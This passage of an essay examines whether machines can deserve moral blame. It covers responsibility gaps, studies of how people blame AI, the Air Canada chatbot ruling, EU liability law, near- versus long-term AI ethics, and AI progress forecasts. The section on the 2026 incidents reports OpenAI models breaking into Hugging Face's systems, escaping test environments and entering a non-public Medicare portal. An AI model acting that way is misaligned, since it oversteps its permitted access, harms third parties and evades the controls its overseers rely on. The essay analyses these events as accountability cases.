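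Some philosophers want people to fill the gap voluntarily. According to Champagne, he and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a human can accept blame in advance for what a robot does, and Maximilian Kiener has argued that a human can accept it afterwards. This works well for some of what victims need. A general who has publicly agreed to answer for a robot can be made to explain, apologise and pay, and will probably test it more carefully. It works less well for blame itself, just as a friend who offers to take the blame for a window you broke can pay for the glass but still isn't the person who broke it.

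So some gaps survive these arguments, but they are narrower than those Matthias described. They arise when everyone involved has taken reasonable care, the machine is not a fit target for blame, and someone is still badly hurt. This can also happen with a medicine or a bridge. *Responsibility gaps and technology* likewise traces the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

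New technology can still make such cases more common, because at first nobody knows what reasonable care involves. In 1990 Batya Friedman discussed a programmer who had released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Worms were new, and his spread much faster than he expected, so it was unclear whether he had been negligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody would accept his excuse today. The excuse that a machine did something unforeseeable becomes less acceptable as people gain experience with that kind of machine, though it may become acceptable again when a new kind appears.

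### Drivers, judges and students

People have to decide whom to blame in practice, whether or not there is a gap in theory. In the mid-1990s Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates. Most of them (83%) thought that computers make decisions or have intentions, but only 21% consistently held a computer morally responsible for an error. The sample was small and unusual, but the students knew how programs work. Most of them seem to have thought, as many philosophers do, that something can make a decision without being to blame for it.

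In a 2020 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and an automated system killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too easy on faulty automated cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than letting courts set the standard.

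Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran two experiments in 2021, with 200 people in each, about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. People blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same task, and judged the two similarly responsible for causing the outcome. But they gave the human more responsibility of other kinds, such as duties connected with the task and its future consequences. They expected both the AI and the human to justify their decisions. This is evidence against the view that ordinary people regard such systems simply as tools, because people don't expect tools to justify themselves.

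*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) brought together 36 studies of what makes people see a machine as a moral agent. The machine's human-like behaviour and appearance can matter, as can the age and culture of the person judging it. The setting also matters, for example whether it is military. Overall, people seem to credit machines with "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency. But researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of this, so the review relies heavily on indirect signs such as blame. A participant who blames a machine may mean that it deserves resentment, or only that it went wrong.

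People can blame a machine without blaming humans any less, just as they can blame a young pickpocket without taking any blame away from the father who trained him. A survey that asks people to divide a hundred points of blame would hide this, since any points they gave the machine would have to come from someone else.

In Awad's experiments, the bias went the other way when both had made mistakes, and people blamed the machine less than the driver. If a car's software fails and everyone blames the driver, the manufacturer may still benefit, without anyone having to claim that the car was a moral agent. The experiments on cars and bail mainly compare a machine with the person who works beside it or could do its job, so we learn less from them about whether blaming a machine protects the company that made it.

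### The airline's chatbot

A court usually has to decide who pays, which is easier than deciding who deserves blame. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back and applied well within that time. The airline refused because its policy, explained on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

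In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the submission remarkable. He said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

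Air Canada's argument was odd because it would have protected the company even if a human employee had given the wrong answer, and companies normally have to answer for what their staff tell customers. So even if the chatbot had been as responsible as a person, that would not have helped Air Canada.

Rivers held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, not merely because it owned the chatbot. He also found that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal deals with small claims, so the ruling is more useful as an illustration than as a precedent.

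Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. Part of Matthias's point therefore survives, because a company may still try to show that it had no way of knowing what its machine would do.

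In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not take up the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament itself had said that AI systems did not need legal personality. An electronic person could pay damages only with money that somebody had given it, so the new status would add little that an insurance fund could not provide.

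The EU's revised directive on defective products applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If the technology is so complex that this would be excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

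Of Matthias's victims, the parents of the child whom the robot dog ran into would have a good claim under these rules, because a toy that can learn to run into children is probably defective, even if its makers were careful. The executive who missed his meeting would get nothing, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of some kinds of data, but not lost business. The court would not have to find that anyone was to blame in either case.

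### "We are sorry"

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said in its statement (2026) that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking abilities, which it had deliberately run without the safeguards it uses for the public. In the statement, OpenAI promised stricter controls but did not apologize. It later said it had deactivated and locked away the unreleased model involved, which looks more like maintenance than punishment.

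*What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes two experts who disagreed about how to describe the attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing it as the work of an agent acting on its own. He said this drew some criticism away from the company and that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both could be right, because someone decided how to run the test, even though nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face.

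OpenAI could have tried to defend itself as Matthias's manufacturer does, by saying that nobody could have predicted what the models would do, but its own technical report made that harder. The company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI concluded that the fault lay as much in the models' alignment (whether they do what people intend) as in its security. A company that tests how well its models can break into computers, and has already seen them escape their test environments, can foresee that they may break into someone else's computers, even if no one could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face.

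Outsiders still had trouble finding out who knew what. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) told OpenAI that the company might have limited the independent audit of the incident. The letter cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had let the auditors see only one week of data. If that is right, the auditors could not easily have determined who had ignored the warnings.

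A second incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June an OpenAI model in training was researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). It got into a non-public part of a portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model had seen patients' records. The company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It did so by emailing a publicly listed address.

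Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October after chief executive Sam Altman declined to come. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said. "We are sorry."

He was apologising for two things, and one was the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that he mentioned "the novelty of this situation". This resembles the excuse of the programmer with the worm, but it is much weaker, because the duty to tell someone that you have broken into their system is not new. People at OpenAI waited, and we can blame them for that without any theory of machine responsibility.

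The other was the breach itself. Kwon said that the models had acted in ways the company had not directed and that this should not have happened, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. He also called the breach accidental, which could mean only that nobody intended it, or that nobody was at fault, as with the technician whose vehicle fell into a hole on Mars. A man whose dog bites a visitor may apologise sincerely even if he had no reason to expect it. If the dog had already bitten the postman, he should also apologise for failing to guard against another bite. Which kind of apology OpenAI owed Australia depends on what its staff knew about their models by mid-June, and the company had traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to May.

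By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law, and whether to make companies report such incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome a reporting requirement. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not sent its email.

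## Why do some ethicists set the question apart from near-term ethics?

Some ethicists think the question of machine responsibility can wait because many practical questions about AI don't depend on it. At the hearing in Sydney, Jason Kwon could apologise for OpenAI without anyone first deciding whether the model deserved blame. Regulators can fine a company and courts can award damages whatever philosophers conclude about machines. These ethicists treat the question as part of long-term ethics, the study of moral problems that arise only, or mainly, with much more advanced AI.

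### Two camps

Worry about very advanced AI goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician Irving Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it would tell them how to control it. The idea became much better known after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and Bill Gates and Elon Musk took up the subject. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Seth Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

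In 2017, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is already dealing with. He defined long-term issues as those that will arise only when AI is much more advanced than it is today, or will arise to a much greater extent then. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) quote these definitions in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*.

Lists of near-term issues usually include data privacy, biased algorithms, self-driving car accidents, and autonomous weapons. Baum adds injuries from robots in hospitals and factories. Lists of long-term issues began with superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human. They later grew to include the effects of advanced AI on international security and the balance of power.

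Neither list includes machine responsibility. A fatal crash raises the near-term question of whether to blame the driver or the manufacturer. Whether the car itself could be to blame is a long-term question by Brundage's definition if that would require a far more advanced car.

### A lawsuit and a prison sentence

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, divided the subject in much the same way in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a Cambridge handbook. They begin with a near-future case in which a bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race. But its approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people it accepts the white applicants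 and rejects the black ones. The algorithm may be using addresses in poor areas, but if it is a neural network, finding that out may be nearly impossible.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask who takes the blame when an AI system fails, and they mention the programmers and the users but not the system itself. They worry that officials will use the system to avoid blame. Even an official who can override the system knows that people will blame her personally if the override goes wrong, so letting the system decide is safer for her career.

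Two sections later, they ask whether a future machine might be a moral patient, a being with moral status. They consider two properties that might give it this status: sentience, or felt experience, and sapience, a set of higher abilities that includes self-awareness and being "a reason-responsive agent".

Fischer and Ravizza base their account of responsibility on that last ability, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it only to ask how people should treat a sapient machine. They come closest to discussing whether a machine can be blamed in an example about punishment. An upload, a digital copy of a human mind, commits a crime and is sentenced to four years in prison. If it runs a thousand times faster than a brain, four calendar years will seem like 4,000 to it, while four years of its own time will pass in a day and a half. They ask whether the sentence should be measured in calendar time or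 the upload's own time. They assume that the upload can be guilty, and few readers will object, because it is a copy of a person.

They also note that a machine might be sapient without being sentient, and say that philosophers have paid little attention to what status such a machine would have. Semler thinks this kind of machine could be responsible for what it does.

It made sense to separate human blame from the nature of machines, since a mortgage applicant can win a lawsuit over an algorithm's decision whether or not the algorithm is sapient. But ethicists then treated human blame as a near-term topic and the nature of machines as a long-term one, and the question of whether a machine could deserve blame didn't clearly belong to either. Those who leave this question out of near-term ethics have given at least five reasons.

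### Overpopulation on Mars

One reason is that a responsible machine would need general intelligence, which is a long way off. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, comes close to this view. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- **Ethical impact agents** do good or harm whether or not anyone intends it. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
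- **Implicit ethical agents** have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that has to give out the right amount.
- **Explicit ethical agents** can work out what to do in many situations, even when moral principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane.
- **Full ethical agents** also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adults are the main example.

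Moor thought robots were unlikely to become full ethical agents "in the foreseeable future, if at all", so he advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. His most serious doubt about even these robots was that ethics depends heavily on common sense, while computers worked best in narrow, well-defined tasks. A relief robot without common sense might give a family of five a single blanket because they had registered under one name. This doubt is closely related to general intelligence, though he does not mention it.

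Others have put the point more bluntly. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen said that whether artificial moral agents would ever be as capable as biological ones was a question for "science fiction and futurism". The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there yet, so he did not see how anyone could worry about it productively.

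One reply draws on a similar argument about superintelligence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was not a threat, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had never claimed it was coming soon. A problem's urgency depends on how long we need to prepare as well as on when it will arrive. Bechtel was already defending machine decisions in 1985, and philosophers still disagree about most of the same points, so it would be unwise to start preparing only when an AI system that could plausibly be blamed appears.

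Ng could answer that work done too early is often wasted. For example, Dennett's view that a machine would have to learn about the world through a body now looks doubtful. But other early work has lasted better. Fischer and Ravizza developed their account for human beings, and it now suggests how to test a loan system.

It is also doubtful that responsibility requires AGI. A ten-year-old who steals from her grandmother is at least a little to blame, although she could do almost none of the work that adults are paid for. A loan system might need to know a lot about families, fear and fraud to see what is wrong with lending to a bullied widow, but it would not need to know how to design a bridge. So even if AGI is far off, a machine that deserves some blame might arrive sooner.

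### Border walls and digital minds

Another reason for delay is that AI is already harming people. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three days later, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of language models, published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

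They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they objected that its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from existing harms, such as companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the growing power of a few people. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls" and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems.

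If we had to choose between helping these workers and deciding whether a chatbot could deserve blame, the workers should come first, because philosophers' disagreement about machine blame causes nobody distress. But the two rarely compete directly. The letter was competing for the attention of newspapers and governments, which a philosophy seminar hardly ever does, and money a university doesn't spend on the seminar will not usually go to the workers.

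Baum replies more generally that near-term and long-term concerns often call for the same work. A government may want to keep a drone that hunts terrorists from killing civilians, and later to keep a superintelligence that trades shares from physically attacking people. In both cases, engineers have to stop a machine from doing damage while it pursues another goal. He also thinks both camps would gain if AI researchers cared more about social benefit and governments had more technical expertise.

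This reply works for only part of the debate about responsibility. Finding out whether psychopaths are moral agents won't make a mortgage algorithm fairer. But finding out whether a loan system responds to a widow's fear or only to the wording of a note would help both debates, because her bank needs to know that before it lets the system handle her application, and a philosopher needs to know it before asking whether the system could be to blame. An ethicist who puts present harms first therefore has a good reason to start with tests like this one and leave questions about philosophical zombies until later.

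### Waiting for an answer about free will

Free will and consciousness are among the oldest unsolved problems in philosophy. If we have to solve them before we can say whether a machine could be responsible, we may wait a very long time. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* says "We don't know" whether there will be robots like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, that people might one day hold responsible and give the same rights as humans.

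Moor calls the possibility of full ethical agents "a wonderful and speculative topic" but says robot ethics can make progress without settling it. If an ethical robot behaves badly, he says, we can hold it causally responsible and repair it. He does not think it needs consciousness to make good moral decisions, any more than a chess program needs consciousness to make good moves. He adds that it doesn't need free will to resist temptation, since engineers might build a robot that is never tempted.

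People blame one another without first settling on a theory of free will, so the unsolved problems about free will and consciousness do not by themselves prevent us from reaching reasonable views about machines. If a machine clearly could not recognise moral reasons, we could say that it was not to blame without knowing whether it felt anything. We would have to decide whether consciousness is necessary for responsibility only if a machine met most of the other conditions.

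In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) rejects Moor's solution, arguing that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If he is right, calling the relief robot an ethical agent already answers part of the hard question, so we cannot use the term and leave that question for later.

A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that practical AI ethics cannot avoid deep questions, because we have to ask what moral agency is to decide whether AI should make moral decisions for us or help us make them. The writer complains that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, care only that the best outcome occurs, even though one of the main questions about AI is whether it matters if a person or a machine brings that outcome about.

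Suppose a hospital is considering a system that chooses who gets a kidney. If only the results matter, the hospital can compare the system's choices with those of its doctors. But a man who doesn't get the kidney may also think that somebody owes him a reason and should be willing to defend it. The hospital then has to know whether the system can answer for its choice or whether a doctor must. To be safe, it could always require a doctor to answer, which seems sensible for now. That would let the hospital act without knowing whether the system can answer for its choices, but it might become hard to defend if the system turned out to explain them better than the doctors did.

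### A register for robots

Some people set the question aside because they think talk of responsible machines protects the companies that make them. In September 2010 two British research councils held a meeting about robots, where people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drew up five rules. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published the rules in a journal as *Principles of Robotics*. The group thought Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics mistakenly treated robots as people, so it addressed its rules to the humans who design, sell and use robots.

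The second rule begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The drafters explain that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more humans will always be responsible, both legally and morally. The fifth rule is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but has none for dogs and cats, and the drafters thought robots should be treated more like cars.

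In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) explains the thinking behind the principles. Officials feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to reassure people. It was mostly the academics who wanted to say that robots are not responsible. They had all seen people become deeply confused about what robots are, and they thought companies and governments could exploit this confusion by presenting robots as responsible for human lives. People might then blame a badly made robot itself for the damage it did.

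Bender, Gebru and their colleagues argue that describing language models as if they had minds leads users to trust the output too much and to see an agent where there isn't one. They hold that the companies that build these models should be accountable for what the models produce.

This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in court or in advertisements, but it is not evidence about machines, since a claim can be true and still useful to a dishonest company. Blaming a machine also would not have to excuse its maker. Bryson seems to accept that the Principles do not settle the philosophical question, since she says that they recommend ways of bringing robots under existing law and do not try to determine what is possible. She also says that if AI could change what it means to be a machine, telling users about the change would satisfy the fourth rule, which requires a robot's nature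 to be transparent. To follow the rule, someone would first have to find out whether the change had happened.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if humans are responsible and robots are not, then using a robot replaces a responsible agent with something that is not responsible. She thinks we need to examine the consequences. When a bank replaces its loan officer with a program, a widow applying for a loan loses someone who could have noticed that she was afraid, and whom she could have blamed for ignoring it. The bank is still liable, but its managers never saw her file. The claim that robots are not responsible therefore makes it more important to decide which jobs they should do. It also leaves room for responsibility gaps, which casts doubt on the assurance that some human will always be to blame.

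### Faulty brakes

Bryson also argues that we could avoid the question by declining to build such machines. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she says that we have to decide what place AI should have and cannot simply discover whether it is a moral agent or a moral patient, because people construct both their machines and their ethical systems. She thinks we are unlikely to find a coherent ethics on which it would be right to give AI a moral standing of its own, and concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

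Part of her reasoning is about ownership. Companies make robots and people buy them, and it is wrong to own a person, so nobody should make a robot that is a person. She accepts that it might be possible to build a robot that suffers, but says doing so would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. Developers could instead choose designs that create no obligations to the robot, with backed-up minds and mass-produced bodies. If a fire destroyed such a robot, its owner could load the backup into another body, so no firefighter would have to risk their life to save it.

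If everyone followed Bryson's proposal to avoid building morally responsible machines, we might never have to decide whether a real machine deserved blame. But developers can follow it only if they know what would make a machine responsible. The proposal therefore gives them a reason to work on that question before they build anything, rather than postpone it.

Developers might also build a morally responsible AI by accident. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that we will inevitably have to give robots moral skills as they become more involved in people's social lives, and that we have strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. For example, a robot that looks after an old man should notice that he has stopped eating because his wife has died, and consider his grief when it offers him food. To care for him safely and kindly, it must recognise moral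 reasons and act on them, which are the main abilities that Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility.

Bryson could say that the robot should have these skills but no capacity to suffer. This would keep it from being a moral agent if Véliz is right. If Semler is right, however, a developer could follow Bryson's advice about suffering exactly and still produce a machine that deserved blame. The argument against owning persons would not clearly apply to that machine, because it would not be a moral patient.

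### A replacement question

The philosopher Blay Whitby, who also helped to write the Principles, suggested in 2008 that we instead ask under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgment from a machine. In 1950, Alan Turing had similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether one could pass for a human in conversation.

Whitby thought that people would sometimes accept such judgments. Developers had already tried to introduce systems that advised on patient care, decisions about who was entitled to social benefits, and medical ethics. He concluded that there were urgent practical problems to deal with, whatever machines might one day become. Asking whether people would accept such judgments soon leads to asking whether they should allow them.

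People can accept a system's decisions without good reason to trust them. The captains near the *Vincennes* wrongly trusted its judgment about the airliner. A benefits office might accept a program's decisions because the program is cheap, or because nobody there has time to check them. Moor says we have to judge both whether a machine is competent to make a decision and whether it is appropriate to let it. A robot might choose a healthier dinner than you would, but you may still want to choose your own.

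Whitby's question is more useful to a hospital manager than whether the software could deserve blame, because the manager can begin to answer it now. But it doesn't fully replace the older question. Someone who thinks that only a being that can answer for its decisions should send people to prison can't decide whether to allow a machine judge without knowing whether the machine can answer for its decisions.

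In *The AI ethics hoax*, the philosopher Tim Crane thinks the question of machine status can be answered now rather than postponed. He welcomes work on the ethics of AI in healthcare, finance and law, and was glad when Oxford opened an institute for it. But he regards the idea that machines could become conscious, or have any moral status of their own, as a science-fiction fantasy. Since he thinks they will never be conscious, he sees no reason to worry about their suffering.

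Crane argues against the claim that a machine could be a moral patient. If responsibility requires consciousness, his view also implies that no machine could ever deserve blame, however intelligent. But someone could agree with him that no machine will ever feel anything and still ask, as Semler does, whether one could be responsible. Moor's doubts about full ethical agents are more modest. A surprising new machine could change his mind, but it is harder to see what machine could change Crane's.

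### Four differences

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several differences. Brundage, for instance, defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. A current system whose effects last for a century does not fit neatly into either category. Prunkl and Whittlestone propose asking about four things separately, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how soon it affects society, how well we understand the problem, and how extreme the effects might be.

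Machine responsibility falls at different points on the four scales. Its effects on society have already begun. Air Canada's lawyers seemed to argue that a chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and people in experiments already blame machines. Some effects could also be long-lasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone complain that researchers neglect the long-term effects of present technology, such as inequalities that today's algorithms might make permanent. If a generation of office workers learned to blame the system, that habit might be just as hard to undo.

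We understand the problem badly, but philosophers can work now on whether a being must have feelings to deserve blame, and better machines might not settle that question. People who forecast when superintelligence will arrive, by contrast, have to wait to find out whether they were right. Ng's remark about Mars therefore applies better to forecasts of what machines will do than to this part of the debate.

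Misjudging whether a single machine is responsible would usually have small effects. A programmer might waste an afternoon resenting a coding agent that could not deserve it. The harm would be greater if we punished thousands of copies of a system that could be wronged, or if companies regularly escaped responsibility by blaming their software, but it would still be far less than human extinction. Someone who studies advanced AI only because it might kill everyone therefore has little reason to study machine blame, and less than someone who wants companies to answer for today's products, even though Brundage's definition puts both extinction risk and machine blame on the long-term side.

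The question is hardest to place by level of technology. A machine that fully deserved blame would probably have to be more advanced than current systems, which can change their moral decisions when someone rewords the question. But a machine might meet some of the conditions for responsibility before others, and on Shoemaker's view it could then be responsible in one way but not in others. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that people who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to prepare for advanced systems now, while those who expect slow progress think there will be time to solve today's problems first.

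## Does the case for waiting hold if AI progress is fast?

People who think it will be centuries before a machine could deserve blame have an easy reason to leave the question to later generations. In the 2010s, at least one leading roboticist thought machines with intentions of their own were that far off. Many forecasters now expect much faster progress, so it matters how much the case for waiting depends on the slow forecast.

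### The intentions of a lizard

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks told people who feared malevolent AI to relax. He thought the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his previous company, iRobot, perhaps had more intention than any other robot. A Roomba can find its way around furniture that someone has moved, and it circles a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and that AI capable of intending us harm would most likely take centuries.

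Brooks thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from recent successes in AI. A program could learn to recognise pictures of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no wants of its own. He did not expect faster computers to supply what was missing. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone landed one on a branch, as birds do, and the breakthrough came mainly from mathematics.

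Brooks also cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts had made similar predictions, which tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It quotes Sotala, who found it curious that Brooks first said nobody knew when human-level AI would come and then confidently put it too far off to worry about. If everyone is guessing, "centuries" is a guess too. Someone in 1850 who knew of the many failed attempts at flight had good reason to doubt that anyone would succeed within sixty years, but not to be sure it would take centuries. MIRI added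 that making such a system safe might take longer than making it work. If AGI were 200 years away and safe AGI 250, the distance to AGI would be little reassurance.

In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an AI researcher noted that most of the field had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it began to work, so experts could be badly wrong even about the next few years. The essay also suggests why the field said so little about questions like machine blame. Early researchers had promised too much and funding had fallen, so their successors learned to stick to problems where they could show progress. At a conference that year, Max Tegmark asked a panel whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, and nobody took up the question. Some of the silence may have been due to professional caution rather than a considered view about how soon AI would advance.

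### Sixteen hours

The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives models programming and research tasks, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated this horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

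A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take people five hours, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a programmer for an afternoon. Horizon estimates also become less certain as models improve. METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. Researchers say a test like this is becoming saturated, meaning that the best systems can do nearly everything in it. It can show that these systems have improved, but not by how much.

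The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent gains look more impressive, because the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was entirely within the harder range.

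A more serious doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the results, and that AI does far worse on messier jobs, citing internal records from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, which is less than a 16-hour horizon alone would suggest. But the estimate for March was 23%, so even on real work the success rate doubled in seven months.

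### 2027 or 2050

The prominent forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were a weak basis for such dates, since nobody knew what horizon would be long enough, or whether any horizon would be.

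METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days after METR published this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

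METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest single reason for the change, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

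Other experts expect AGI much later. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put it at 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the survey used a demanding definition, under which a system had to beat a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Even what now counts as a slow forecast therefore suggests about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying these medians gives only a rough estimate.

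Forecasts of AI progress can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the evidence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a series of surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In 2016, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey, from December 2024, that date was 2042. But when respondents to the same survey were asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, and the survey's authors could not fully explain the gap.

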